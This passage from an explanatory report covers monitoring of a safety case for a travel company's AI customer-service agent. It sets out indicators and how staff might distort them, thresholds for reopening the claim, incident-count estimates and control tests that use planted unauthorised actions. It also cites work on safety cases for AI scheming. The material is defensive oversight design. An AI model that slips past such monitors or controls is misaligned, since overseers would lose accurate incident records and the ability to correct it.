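| Human take-overs per 1,000 sessions | Staff correct mistakes without recording them | Compare with staff's changes to bookings | Managers discourage staff from stepping in | Read random sessions where nobody stepped in | Head of customer service, weekly |
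| Share of alerts resolved within 30 minutes | Staff start the clock late | Use the monitor's own timestamps | Staff dismiss real alerts to save time | Have a second person judge random dismissed alerts | Security team, weekly |
| Average days from incident to discovery | Staff enter a later date for the incident | Use the date in the session record | Staff stop searching old sessions, so only quick discoveries count | Search a random sample of old sessions | Head of risk, monthly |

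The owner is responsible for producing the figure, and the company's auditors carry out the checks. Under the European code, the executive who oversees risk monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development. At the travel company, the head of risk should therefore not report to the manager who wants to launch the agent in more countries.

Only the rate of serious incidents affects the launch, so staff have less reason to distort the other five indicators.

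### When to reopen the claim

Before the company sees any results, it should decide which ones would reopen the claim. Otherwise a manager who wants the launch to go ahead can find a reason to treat a bad month as an exception. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's statement that it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

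The European code is more specific, requiring developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold and to update their model report if one of them occurs. Other reasons for an update include serious incidents, near misses, access to additional tools and changes in how people use the model. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change. By that standard, the travel company should have reviewed its claim before it gave the agent a browser.

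The incident rate needs a trigger that works even when the log is incomplete. Suppose the company reopened the claim whenever its own log reached 20 incidents in a month. If the true rate were 1.2 per 100,000 and the log were complete, the company would reopen the claim in about 82% of months. If the log contained only half of the incidents, it would do so in about 2%. The trigger should therefore use the estimate from both sources.

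| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The estimate from the log and customer reports reaches 20 incidents per 2,000,000 sessions | Reopen the main claim and postpone the launch |
| The log contains less than three-quarters of the incidents that customers reported | Withdraw the published rate until the auditors have found the cause |
| More than 5% of actions go through uncounted tools | Reopen the main claim and count those tools |
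| Engineers want to give the agent a new tool | Review the claim before the agent can use it |
| Controls stop fewer than 99% of planted unauthorised actions | Have a person confirm every refund over £500 |
| A serious incident happens while the other indicators look normal | Find out what they missed and add or change an indicator |
| The same kind of incident recurs before the investigation of the last one has finished | Stop the agent from taking that kind of action |

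The last two rows follow a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues to monitor the indicators themselves. If losses occur when no earlier indicator has breached its threshold, the set of indicators is inadequate. If breaches arrive faster than the safety team can analyse them, the team has lost control of the problem and the operator must act immediately.

Reopening means that the company examines the claim again, not that it shuts the agent down. This matters because the estimate will often raise false alarms, and a company that had to withdraw its agent after every one would soon abandon the rule. Suppose there were really only 12 incidents, the log contained 6 and customers reported 4. On average, 2 incidents would appear in both, giving the correct estimate of 12. But about 27% of the time, only one or none would appear in both by chance, and the estimate would be 24 or more.

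The company also needs a default for cases it can't resolve. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. The travel company can give its investigators ten working days. If they can't show by then that the rate is below the limit, the agent can no longer issue large refunds without a person's approval, so nobody benefits from a slow investigation.

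One bad result should put the claim in doubt, even after a long clean record. A common formula for estimating how likely an indicator is to stay within its threshold is (clean months + 1) / (all months + 2). After 23 clean months it gives 96%, and a breach in the 24th lowers it only to 92%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that raises confidence gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold and cuts it immediately after a breach. The rule has been demonstrated only in a simulation of a car component that detects traffic cones, and it deliberately departs from the standard way of updating probabilities. But it suits the travel company, because re-examining a sound claim is a much smaller problem than relying on a false one.

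After a reopening, the company can restore the claim once three new months of data from both sources support it. It could instead raise the limit to 2 per 100,000, but it would have to explain why twice as many serious incidents are acceptable, and it shouldn't make that change in response to a month above the old limit.

Three results from the invented month require a response. The estimate is 24 incidents, the log contains only half of the incidents that customers reported, and the agent takes 15% of its actions in the browser. The company postpones the launch, replaces the published 0.6 with "16 known incidents and an estimated 24", and adds the browser to the counting rule. It also requires a person to approve large refunds while the auditors investigate the four incidents that the log missed.

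Strict rules for reopening a claim put more pressure on the people who record incidents, because they know that a few more incidents could delay the launch. Customer complaints should therefore go directly to the head of risk as well as to the support team. The company should also tell staff that hiding an incident will affect their pay but a reopened claim won't.
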